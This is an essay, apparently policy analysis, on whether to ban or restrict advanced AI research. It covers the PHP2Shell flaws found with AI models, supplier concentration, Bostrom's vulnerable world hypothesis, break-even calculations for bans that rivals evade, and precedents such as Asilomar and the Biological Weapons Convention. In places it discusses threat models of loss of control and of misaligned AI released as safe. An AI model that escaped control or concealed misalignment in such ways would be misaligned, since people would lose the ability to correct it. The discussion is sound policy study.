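After the repairs came out, attempts quickly ran into the millions. But *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that decoy servers and other monitors run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 hostile requests from over 600 addresses. It also reported that Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company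 Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, which he had deliberately made easier to attack. By then, nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation.

Experts were right on 26 October that there were no confirmed reports of break-ins, but break-ins had already happened. The security company Dream later found 24 compromised firewalls, devices meant to keep attackers out of a network, and dated most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October. According to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, Dream suspects a Chinese group. The group found about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 in four countries, and combined the PHP flaws with a flaw in Linux to gain full control. It then concentrated on two firewalls that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation.

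Even so, the mass attack that people had feared did not come. On 30 October, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that over 22.6 million exposed systems might be vulnerable, but that attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular publishing software. In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw had reopened the same line of attack. In December, Irei was still asking whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The known damage is small, possibly because of some of the precautions that now look excessive.

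### Did broad access help the defenders?

Naam argues that people can defend infrastructure only if they have broad access to AI. The discovery of the PHP flaws fits his argument well. Calif used only generally available models, with no special tools, and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model. PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years without recognising how serious it was. They also had very little money, so they needed outsiders to look at the code, and broad access lets more outsiders do so.

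This doesn't show that broad access was necessary. OpenAI was paying for Calif's audit, so it would presumably have let Calif use the model even if no one else could. Limited access can also produce large gains for defenders, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. An AI company can also do the work itself. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which the company's cyber model confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote a repair for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw could help someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it, and the firewall attackers needed a Linux flaw for that same purpose.

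Dream found signs that the attackers, too, had used AI models (DeepSeek and Kimi, both Chinese) and had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It is unclear how much this helped them. A ban on open-weight models would still have left them with Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's closed models. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gave no protection in this case either, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale to the public when Calif used it, and an attacker could have used it too.

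The defenders' main advantage was having two months in which hardly anyone else knew about the flaws, even though many people had access to the models that found them. Naam's case for broad access is therefore stronger if it comes with rules about secrecy, which somebody has to persuade competing companies to follow. The defenders were also lucky that the flaws turned out to be hard to exploit, and Whittaker warns that the next ones may not be.

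Finding flaws is also only part of defence. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, points out that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP in October. Some devices are so old that their makers no longer repair them. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) describes a worse case, the equipment that controls power grids, pipelines and waterworks. Much of it still uses communication methods from between 1979 and the early 1990s, with no encryption and often no proper check on who is giving the orders. Duncan fears cheap AI-powered attacks on this equipment far more than a rogue superintelligence, and he also objects to a few companies locking everyone else out of AI. But his example is a problem for Naam's argument. The owners of such equipment don't need AI to find out that it is insecure, and access to a better model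 won't give them the money to replace it, while attackers can use that model straight away.

Broad access seems to have helped both attackers and defenders, but defenders more, because they found the flaws first and kept them secret. The result could easily be different for a flaw that is easier to exploit or takes longer to fix.

### How plural is the AI industry?

Calif and Wiz discovered the PHP flaws independently, but both used GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a small example of a general problem with counting AI systems, which is that many users and products depend on a few suppliers.

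| What AI depends on | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only one |
| Factories for those chips | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the great majority |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia leads; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design alternatives |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 60% of the world market |
| Leading closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
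| Leading open-weight models | Mostly Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), Zhipu and DeepSeek |

The market for AI models is fairly competitive, with the leading closed developers close together and open-weight models only months behind. But probably no more than a dozen or so companies can train a model close to the frontier, so the millions of people who use AI and the thousands of companies that build products on it have few developers to choose from.

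Counting the companies in the cloud computing market can mislead, because the three largest all rely on chips from TSMC. If TSMC's factories stopped, the three companies' existing computers would keep working, but none of them could easily expand. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, which doesn't account for this shared dependence. In late 2025 Amazon had about 29% of the market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group. The squares of these shares add up to 1,410, and the remaining companies add almost nothing if they are all very small. Dividing 10,000 by 1,410 gives about seven, so by this measure the market is roughly as concentrated as one with seven equal companies.

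Their ownership also overlaps. Google competes with Anthropic, has invested in it and supplies it with chips. Amazon is another investor and supplier, and Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, has invested in Anthropic too. The companies' engineers may also be closely connected. Duncan estimates that any two engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area are about two acquaintances apart, and doubts that outside inspectors from such a close-knit group can be truly independent. He admits his estimate is rough because it ignores how many acquaintances people share, but Buterin had the same worry about the independence of the people behind Bitcoin.

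Rival AI services have already failed together because they relied on the same infrastructure company. On 18 November 2025, a file at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, unexpectedly doubled in size and crashed software throughout the company's network. ChatGPT and Claude have different owners and run on different models, but many users could reach neither for several hours. An institution using one to check the other could have lost both.

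The Cloudflare failure did not harm the models themselves, and losing chatbots for a few hours is not a catastrophe. But a network that relied on AI for its defence would need such dependencies identified in advance, and nobody keeps a complete list. The same concentration is useful to governments that want to curb AI, because inspecting a handful of chip suppliers is far easier than inspecting everyone who uses their chips.

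## Does a dangerous capability justify banning the research?

The small number of chip suppliers makes a ban on advanced AI easier to enforce, but it doesn't settle whether a ban would be wise. The simplest argument for one is that AI research could produce something catastrophic, so governments should ban it. That conclusion needs at least five further premises:

1. The harm is likely enough to justify a ban, and not merely possible.
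2. A ban would lower the risk and not just move the work to less careful people.
3. The defensive uses that people would lose are worth less than the harm they would avoid.
4. No milder measure would do.
5. Enforcing the ban would cause less harm than the ban prevents.

Someone who believes AI might kill everyone can still oppose a ban by rejecting any one of these. The dispute over them is older than today's AI and at first concerned several technologies.

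### Relinquishment and its critics

In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity give up some kinds of research because the knowledge itself was too dangerous. He called this relinquishment. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) and robots as intelligent as people. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but Joy thought these newer technologies would depend mainly on knowledge, which anyone can copy, and that some of their products could copy themselves.

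Joy anticipated several of the objections. He considered building defences against the new technologies, but thought they would come too late and be about as dangerous as the threats. A nanotechnological immune system for the planet, for example, might attack the living things it was meant to protect. He admitted that inspectors would have to work on an unprecedented scale, because these technologies are commercial, and that people would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics and report forbidden work, even if they would suffer badly for it.

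Max More, a philosopher who champions technological progress, answered Joy's essay in May 2000 with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier thinking on the subject. More's broader alternative, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), replies to the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain in some form.

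The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a serious or irreversible threat. The stronger version in the Wingspread Declaration, from the late 1990s, calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

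More objects that people who apply the precautionary principle imagine the worst case for a new technology, assume that restrictions do no harm, and neglect natural dangers, such as disease and hunger, that the technology might reduce. He argues that if earlier generations had applied it widely, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. His proactionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. They must show that the harm is severe and significantly probable, count the opportunities lost, keep the restriction in proportion, and set a point at which to reconsider it.

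*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) contrasts people who would act and fix problems along the way with those who would try to foresee and solve the problems before acting.

The strong precautionary principle is hard to apply to AI because a ban on research could also cause harm, for instance by leaving people without the tools to stop an epidemic. Applying the principle consistently would mean forbidding both the research and the ban. The weak version avoids this contradiction but doesn't settle whether a ban is a cost-effective measure.

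More's principle is no better suited to extinction. It favours learning by doing, and compensating people or repairing the damage when something goes wrong, none of which is possible if everyone is dead. Its priorities also conflict, because it ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones and irreversible harms above temporary ones, and extinction caused by AI is both hypothetical and irreversible. Either way, people have to estimate how likely the harm is.

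### Possible or probable?

In his 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, Goertzel accused Bostrom of carelessly treating disaster as likely in the more practical chapters, although Goertzel thought the formal arguments showed only that it was possible. One chapter, for example, is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" Goertzel read its answer as roughly "maybe", and noted that the book has no matching chapter on whether the default outcome is utopia.

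Goertzel agrees that many possible minds would be far more powerful than people and wouldn't care about them, but he disputes that the AIs people actually build will probably be like that. He points out that physics also allows a person's head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody takes precautions against that. A mind picked at random might well be indifferent to people, but engineers design an AI, teach it and work with it, and its successors start from there.

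He is right that a mere possibility can't justify a ban, since it is also possible that the banned AI would have been the only thing able to save humanity from a plague. But the argument for a ban doesn't require disaster to be probable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt work on superintelligence, argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance means 80 million. Bostrom could therefore accept that extinction is unlikely and still want strict limits.

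Goertzel's own estimates have the weakness he criticises. He says that nobody knows enough to put even a rough number on how many of the likely superintelligences would seek power and resources. Without that knowledge, a confident low estimate of the risk is as unjustified as a confident high one. Yet later in the same review, he writes that the odds of AI killing everyone are "not that high" and that the odds of AI saving people from terrorists with other advanced weapons are "pretty high", though he admits that these are subjective guesses.

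He suggests learning more by experimenting on AIs less intelligent than people to see under what conditions they turn against their makers. A ban on all AI research would also stop these experiments, which are one of the few ways to find out whether the ban is necessary.

### Drawing a black ball

Bostrom's best reply came four years later in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy.

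His example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Before doing the research, physicists couldn't have known that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, anyone could have destroyed a city.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines both terms. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over ten years. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

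- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. A technology that let each of them destroy a city would be what he calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, even if almost nobody else wanted to use it.

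He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and each has a rough counterpart among the dangers of AI.

| What makes the technology a black ball | Bostrom's example | Similar danger from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | The easy nuclear bomb | Criminals use an AI to design a pathogen |
| Powerful parties gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | States or companies take reckless risks to win a race |
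| Many people each gain by doing slight damage | Much worse global warming | Companies hand over one decision after another until people have lost control |
| The technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Developers release a misaligned AI that they sincerely think is safe |

The hypothesis strengthens the case for restrictions in three ways. People can't learn from extinction as they learn from plane crashes. Nobody can take back published knowledge, or in Bostrom's words, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." And a single black ball may be enough to cause disaster. If each of 100 inventions independently had a 1% chance of being one, the chance of drawing at least one would be about 63%.

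Nuclear history also shows how far experts can be wrong about a first attempt. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. In 1954 American scientists expected a new type of bomb to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, and at most 8 million. The actual force was 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom observes that humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not in the first.

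Bostrom regards it as an open question whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure that there isn't one. He calls stopping invention in general "exceedingly unpromising", because almost all inventive activity would have to end everywhere. He thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

He is almost as doubtful about banning a single field after someone has discovered that it is dangerous. If the American government had learned of the easy bomb and closed every physics department, it couldn't have explained why without giving away the secret. Out-of-work physicists would have tried to guess the reason, some would have guessed correctly, and a few of those would have told their friends. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery independently. The government could then have tried to confiscate all glass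 and batteries, using police raids and informers.

A ban on advanced AI would be easier to enforce than a ban on the imaginary bomb, as long as advanced AI depends on scarce chips and large data centres. But the bomb example shows that the fact that a discovery can't be undone supports both sides. It is a reason to stop research before the discovery, and also a reason to doubt that a ban can hold afterwards.

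### When a ban lowers the risk

Bostrom changes the story of the first atomic test to show that fear of a rival can also make it hard to delay dangerous research. In his version, the calculations leave a 1% chance that the bomb will burn up the atmosphere, and physicists need ten more years to find out whether it would. The leaders of the American project would presumably want everyone to wait, but they would also fear that Germany wouldn't, so they might test the bomb anyway.

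Whether a ban on advanced AI reduces the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether others obey it. Suppose the risk over the next few decades is 10% without a ban, 1% with a ban that everyone obeys, and 25% if a less careful builder evades the ban. If the chance of evasion is 20%, the overall risk with a ban is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25%, or 5.8%, nearly half the risk without one. If the chance of evasion is 50%, the overall risk is 13%, which is higher than without a ban.

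The ban lowers the risk only if the chance of evasion is below 37.5%. This break-even point is what a fully successful ban would gain (10 − 1 = 9 percentage points) divided by the difference in risk between evasion and compliance (25 − 1 = 24 points). The table shows what happens when the figures change.

| Risk without a ban | Risk if everyone complies | Risk if someone evades the ban | The ban lowers the risk if the chance of evasion is below |
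|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 25% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 1% | 25% | 79.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 1% | 15% | 64.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 50% | 18.4% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 37.5% |

People who think AI is already very dangerous in the hands of today's developers should accept a ban even if some people would evade it. If the risk were 30% without a ban and 25% when someone evaded one, the ban would reduce the risk however often people broke it. Those who trust today's developers but fear their rivals should support a ban only if they expect almost everyone to comply. Two people can therefore agree about how often a ban would fail and still disagree about whether to have one.

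In the last row of the table, all three risks are ten times smaller, yet the break-even point is the same. The likelihood of catastrophe doesn't affect the break-even point if all three risks change in proportion. It does matter once the calculation includes the other downsides of a ban, since those don't shrink along with the danger from AI.

The figure for full compliance also needs a justification. A ban that lapses after ten years may only postpone the risk, unless people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety. If computing power stays the same, the pause only adds risk, because people are exposed for longer to the systems that already exist. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory resumes work with more of it and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In the paper's example,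 a pause reduces the total risk if it begins before about month 13 of the takeoff and increases it if it begins later. But the paper warns that the faster progress after a pause could itself be dangerous.

### How likely is evasion, and how bad?

In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several ways a pause could put AI in worse hands. Research might go underground, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security might shift it from civilian laboratories to military ones, which would be less open and more interested in destructive uses. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when it was needed.

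*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a similar case, in which one country is six months behind another. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and to 27% if both do. The rival's refusal to pause makes little difference over this period because the rival makes most of its progress by copying the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less to copy, so the rival needs the whole 12 months to catch up, after which it would overtake the leader.

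These results depend on what happens after one country builds an AI better than human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that the first country to do so ends the danger from both countries' systems, perhaps through some defensive action. On that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries reduces the risk to 7%. If the slower and less careful country instead completes its own AI, the same pause leaves the risk at 79%. The 7% figure therefore relies on something close to Turchin and Denkenberger's one-AI solution.

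In Gan's model, some rules that the leading country adopts alone make its own AI safer but increase the risk to the world, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are very capable and a reckless rival can catch up.

The chance of evasion depends on what governments believe about the danger. In the game that Roussel and colleagues analysed, a state that thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough does best to pause even if its rival races. Convincing evidence of danger would therefore make a ban more desirable and evasion less likely. But a government that privately thinks the danger is exaggerated, and joins a ban only under pressure, has a strong reason to cheat.

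Evasion may also become more tempting over time. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a rival could catch up with the paused leader faster if it began cheating later. It would need 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have less time to react, so the two countries would need more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

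### What people would give up

A ban also removes whatever protection AI would have provided. Goertzel argues that technology allows fewer people, with less training, to do more harm. As of 2015, biological weapons had been hard to use because wind, sun and rain tend to disperse or destroy them, but better genetic engineering might remove that obstacle. Intelligence agencies were already collecting far more video and audio than they could examine. Goertzel thinks advanced AI could be the best defence against the attacks that new technology makes easier, so stopping AI while other technologies advance might make people less safe.

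Joy's proposal partly avoids this objection because he would give up several dangerous technologies together. Goertzel replies that stopping all of them would require a global police state, which would be ethically doubtful and probably wouldn't work. He adds that humanity has never known where its inventions would lead. That is true, but as with Naam's argument, history is a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

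The value of the lost defences depends on where the threats come from. If everyone had obeyed a ban on models that can find software flaws, the security researchers who audited PHP would have lost their best tool, but attackers would have lost it too. A pathogen that somebody could design without AI would be just as dangerous under a ban, and people would have one less way to detect it or develop a vaccine. It would be worse if someone evaded the ban, because honest people would face a hostile AI without a comparable AI of their own. The 25% risk in the example might therefore be partly a result of the ban. This is a particular problem for people who expect a network of AIs to restrain a rogue member, because the careful developers who obeyed the ban would have left the network.

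If AI would have prevented other disasters that carry a 3% risk, a ban would add 3 percentage points to the danger whether or not people obeyed it, and the break-even chance of evasion would fall from 37.5% to 25%. If enforcing the ban added another 2 points, by causing a war or helping a dictator, the break-even chance would fall to 16.7%. In the last row of the table, where the risk from AI without a ban is only 1%, the same 5 extra points would raise the total risk to 5.1% even if everyone obeyed the ban, so it matters whether the harm is reasonably likely or merely possible.

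AI could also do a great deal of good besides preventing catastrophes. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, so that they lived about 1,400 years. If the only aim is to maximise the remaining life expectancy of people alive today, superintelligence is worth building unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is about 33%.

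In *Full speed ahead*, the philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The calculation's main weakness is that it leaves out people who have not yet been born. If their lives count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it slightly improves humanity's chance of survival. Bostrom accepts that the calculation is incomplete. Replying to critics of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that this standpoint is the correct one, all things considered.

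Even from that standpoint, Bostrom often recommends some delay. Researchers will probably learn most about an AI's safety once they can test the actual system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before using it widely. This is nearly the opposite of a research ban, because it delays only deployment. It assumes that a developer with a finished AGI would be willing to wait and able to keep it secure, and both are doubtful in a race.

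### Milder measures and the cost of enforcement

A ban is justified only if it is better than the best alternative, not just better than having no rules. In Bostrom's example from biology, a government could let anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, ban the technology, or let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. The last option would still give honest scientists what they need. An AI company takes the same approach when it keeps a model on its own servers and checks what customers do with it.

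*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives two reasons why milder limits on AI might fail. First, nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous abilities, so a limit meant to stop just short of them may be too high. Second, AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so if governments restrict only one, developers can continue with the other. These are good reasons for a wide safety margin, but they don't show that every milder measure would fail. The proposal itself mentions the option of starting with cheaper steps and adding stronger ones as political support grows.

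In the running example, suppose that licences and safety tests would reduce the risk from 10% to 7%. A ban that everyone obeyed would reduce it to 6%, including the 5 points of extra danger. The ban would be safer than the licences and tests only if the chance of evasion were below about 4%. Compared with doing nothing, the ban would be safer up to a chance of evasion four times as high.

The harm done by enforcement depends largely on what the enforcers have to monitor. Large data centres are easier to monitor than ideas because they are few and conspicuous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions tracking AI researchers' whereabouts and monitoring their computers to stop them from working in secret. The vulnerable world hypothesis leads Bostrom to imagine much more extreme surveillance, in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and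 AI alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

Bostrom's support for the surveillance collar is qualified. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as saying that the case for such surveillance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable, and notes that he goes on to discuss the dangers. Surveillance that strong could also stop all opposition to the government, so a ban enforced this way might reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI but increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Goertzel objects to a police state but admits that his own AI Nanny would be one "in a sense". He hopes that compassion and an end to material scarcity would make it unlike earlier police states.

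### Differential development

Between a ban and unrestricted research, people can try to influence the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and to speed up those that protect people. The order can matter even if people eventually invent everything possible. A vaccine that arrives a year before an engineered virus may save millions of lives, far more than one that arrives a year after it.

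Bostrom's clearest example is enriching uranium with lasers. He would discourage research into it because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He would encourage research into better ways to detect disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue that people can deliberately favour safer technologies, as governments have done by promoting low-emission technologies to limit climate change. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing early: defences against a danger, improvements that make a risky technology safer, and less risky substitutes for it. An earlier working paper, *Differential technology development*, proposed the same approach under that more common name.

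The method also needs less agreement than a ban does. A country can develop vaccines, repair its software and pay for alignment research without waiting for its rivals. Suppose such work reduced the risk in the example from 10% to 6% without a ban. A ban alone, with a 30% chance of evasion, would leave a risk of 8.2%, leaving aside its other drawbacks. But the defences could also make a ban more effective. If they reduced the danger from an evader from 25% to 15%, the risk under the ban would fall to 5.2%. People who want a ban therefore have good reason to build the defences first.

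Differential development works only if people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. In Bostrom's original urn, nobody can know a ball's colour before drawing it, so nobody can choose which to draw. He therefore suggests giving the balls different textures, which offer some clue to their colour. Sandbrink and colleagues likewise say that people must be able to foresee a technology's effects and alter its timing, and conclude that both are sometimes possible. Even then, if attackers have a permanent advantage over defenders, the method only buys time.

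AI is hard to classify as either protective or dangerous. Goertzel treats it mainly as a defence against other technologies and would speed it up, while Bostrom, in his 2014 book, treats it mainly as a danger and favours delay. Both could accept the principle and still recommend opposite policies. Dividing AI research into protective and dangerous kinds helps somewhat, since research on alignment or secure software is more protective than research on self-improvement. But a model that finds software flaws for programmers to repair can also find them for attackers.

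When one technology serves both purposes, developers can still control who gets it first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

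## Past and recent cases of research held back as too dangerous

Although nobody can measure in advance how many people would evade a ban on AI research, scientists and governments have tried to restrict dangerous work before. Some of these limits lasted as long as anyone thought necessary, but a treaty that most countries have signed failed almost immediately.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria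 new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. The field was small, most of its members knew one another, and public bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of the work. The pause lasted seven months, until about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with graded rules. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants.

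Competition put the rules under more strain. In 1977 biologists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. They said they destroyed the results and started again. The epidemics people had feared never came, and the NIH relaxed most of the rules within a few years.

Supporters of a pause on AI often cite Asilomar, which shows that scientists can stop voluntarily, before any disaster, and start again under agreed rules. But Berg himself doubted that this would work in every field. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that publicly funded scientists have to act early, because it is too late once company scientists dominate a field. Company scientists have dominated AI for years.

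### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Its negotiators feared weapons that could kill enormous numbers of civilians and might spread back to the attacker. More than 180 states have joined, and the ban has no end date. It allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes but doesn't mention research.

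The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty but broke it from the start. In the 1970s it built Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. The secret programme, which also included military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Britain and the United States learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

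The treaty has no inspectors. Inspections might not have helped much, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory use similar equipment. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because inspections might expose companies' secrets.

This is the worst precedent for a ban on AI. Most members of the treaty have no known weapons programme, so it may well have discouraged many states. But one large evader can matter more than a hundred states that comply, and the countries that obeyed the treaty didn't know for well over a decade that a superpower was violating it.

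### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and American law treated encryption software as a munition. By the 1990s internet businesses needed it too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, feared that foreign states and criminals would use encryption it could not break. Companies therefore needed a licence to sell encryption abroad, although Americans could use any encryption at home. Companies could usually get a licence only for products with short, weak keys.

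Large companies mostly obeyed the export rules. Netscape, for example, offered one browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days. Individual programmers were much harder to control. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, which the rules didn't restrict. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution.

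Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling encryption that American companies weren't allowed to export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of the export controls in January 2000.

US export controls on encryption were of some use to the NSA, since they probably delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years. But they also did lasting harm, because many websites kept supporting the weak versions made for export long after they had any reason to, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still exploit this.

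### Dangerous viruses and mirror cells

In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether such a virus might arise naturally. Critics of this "gain-of-function" research feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic. The critics gained support in 2014, when US government laboratories made serious mistakes with anthrax and smallpox.

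That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. *The New York Times* later reported that the pause affected 21 projects and that the NIH let ten of them resume. No funded laboratory openly defied the pause, but it didn't apply to research with private or foreign funding. Its boundaries were also vague. In 2016, for instance, the NIH decided that a project on bat coronaviruses involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology wasn't covered.

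The government ended the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, and replaced it with case-by-case review. Scientists and politicians never agreed whether the research was worth the risk, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension.

Another group of biologists has tried to stop a danger much earlier. Many molecules in living things are left-handed or right-handed, like gloves, and all known life uses the same versions. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a cell, which could then spread almost unchecked through people, animals and plants. Several of the scientists had worked towards making one. They asked laboratories not to build mirror organisms, and funders not to fund such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. They wanted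 work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because some may make good medicines.

The request has no end date, and nobody is known to have defied it. This is only limited evidence that scientists will hold back dangerous research, because complying meant they had to give up little. The same scientists thought that a mirror cell was at least ten years away, and there are few buyers for one.

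### Eighteen days without two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending software. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals, inside and outside the country, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees and came in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

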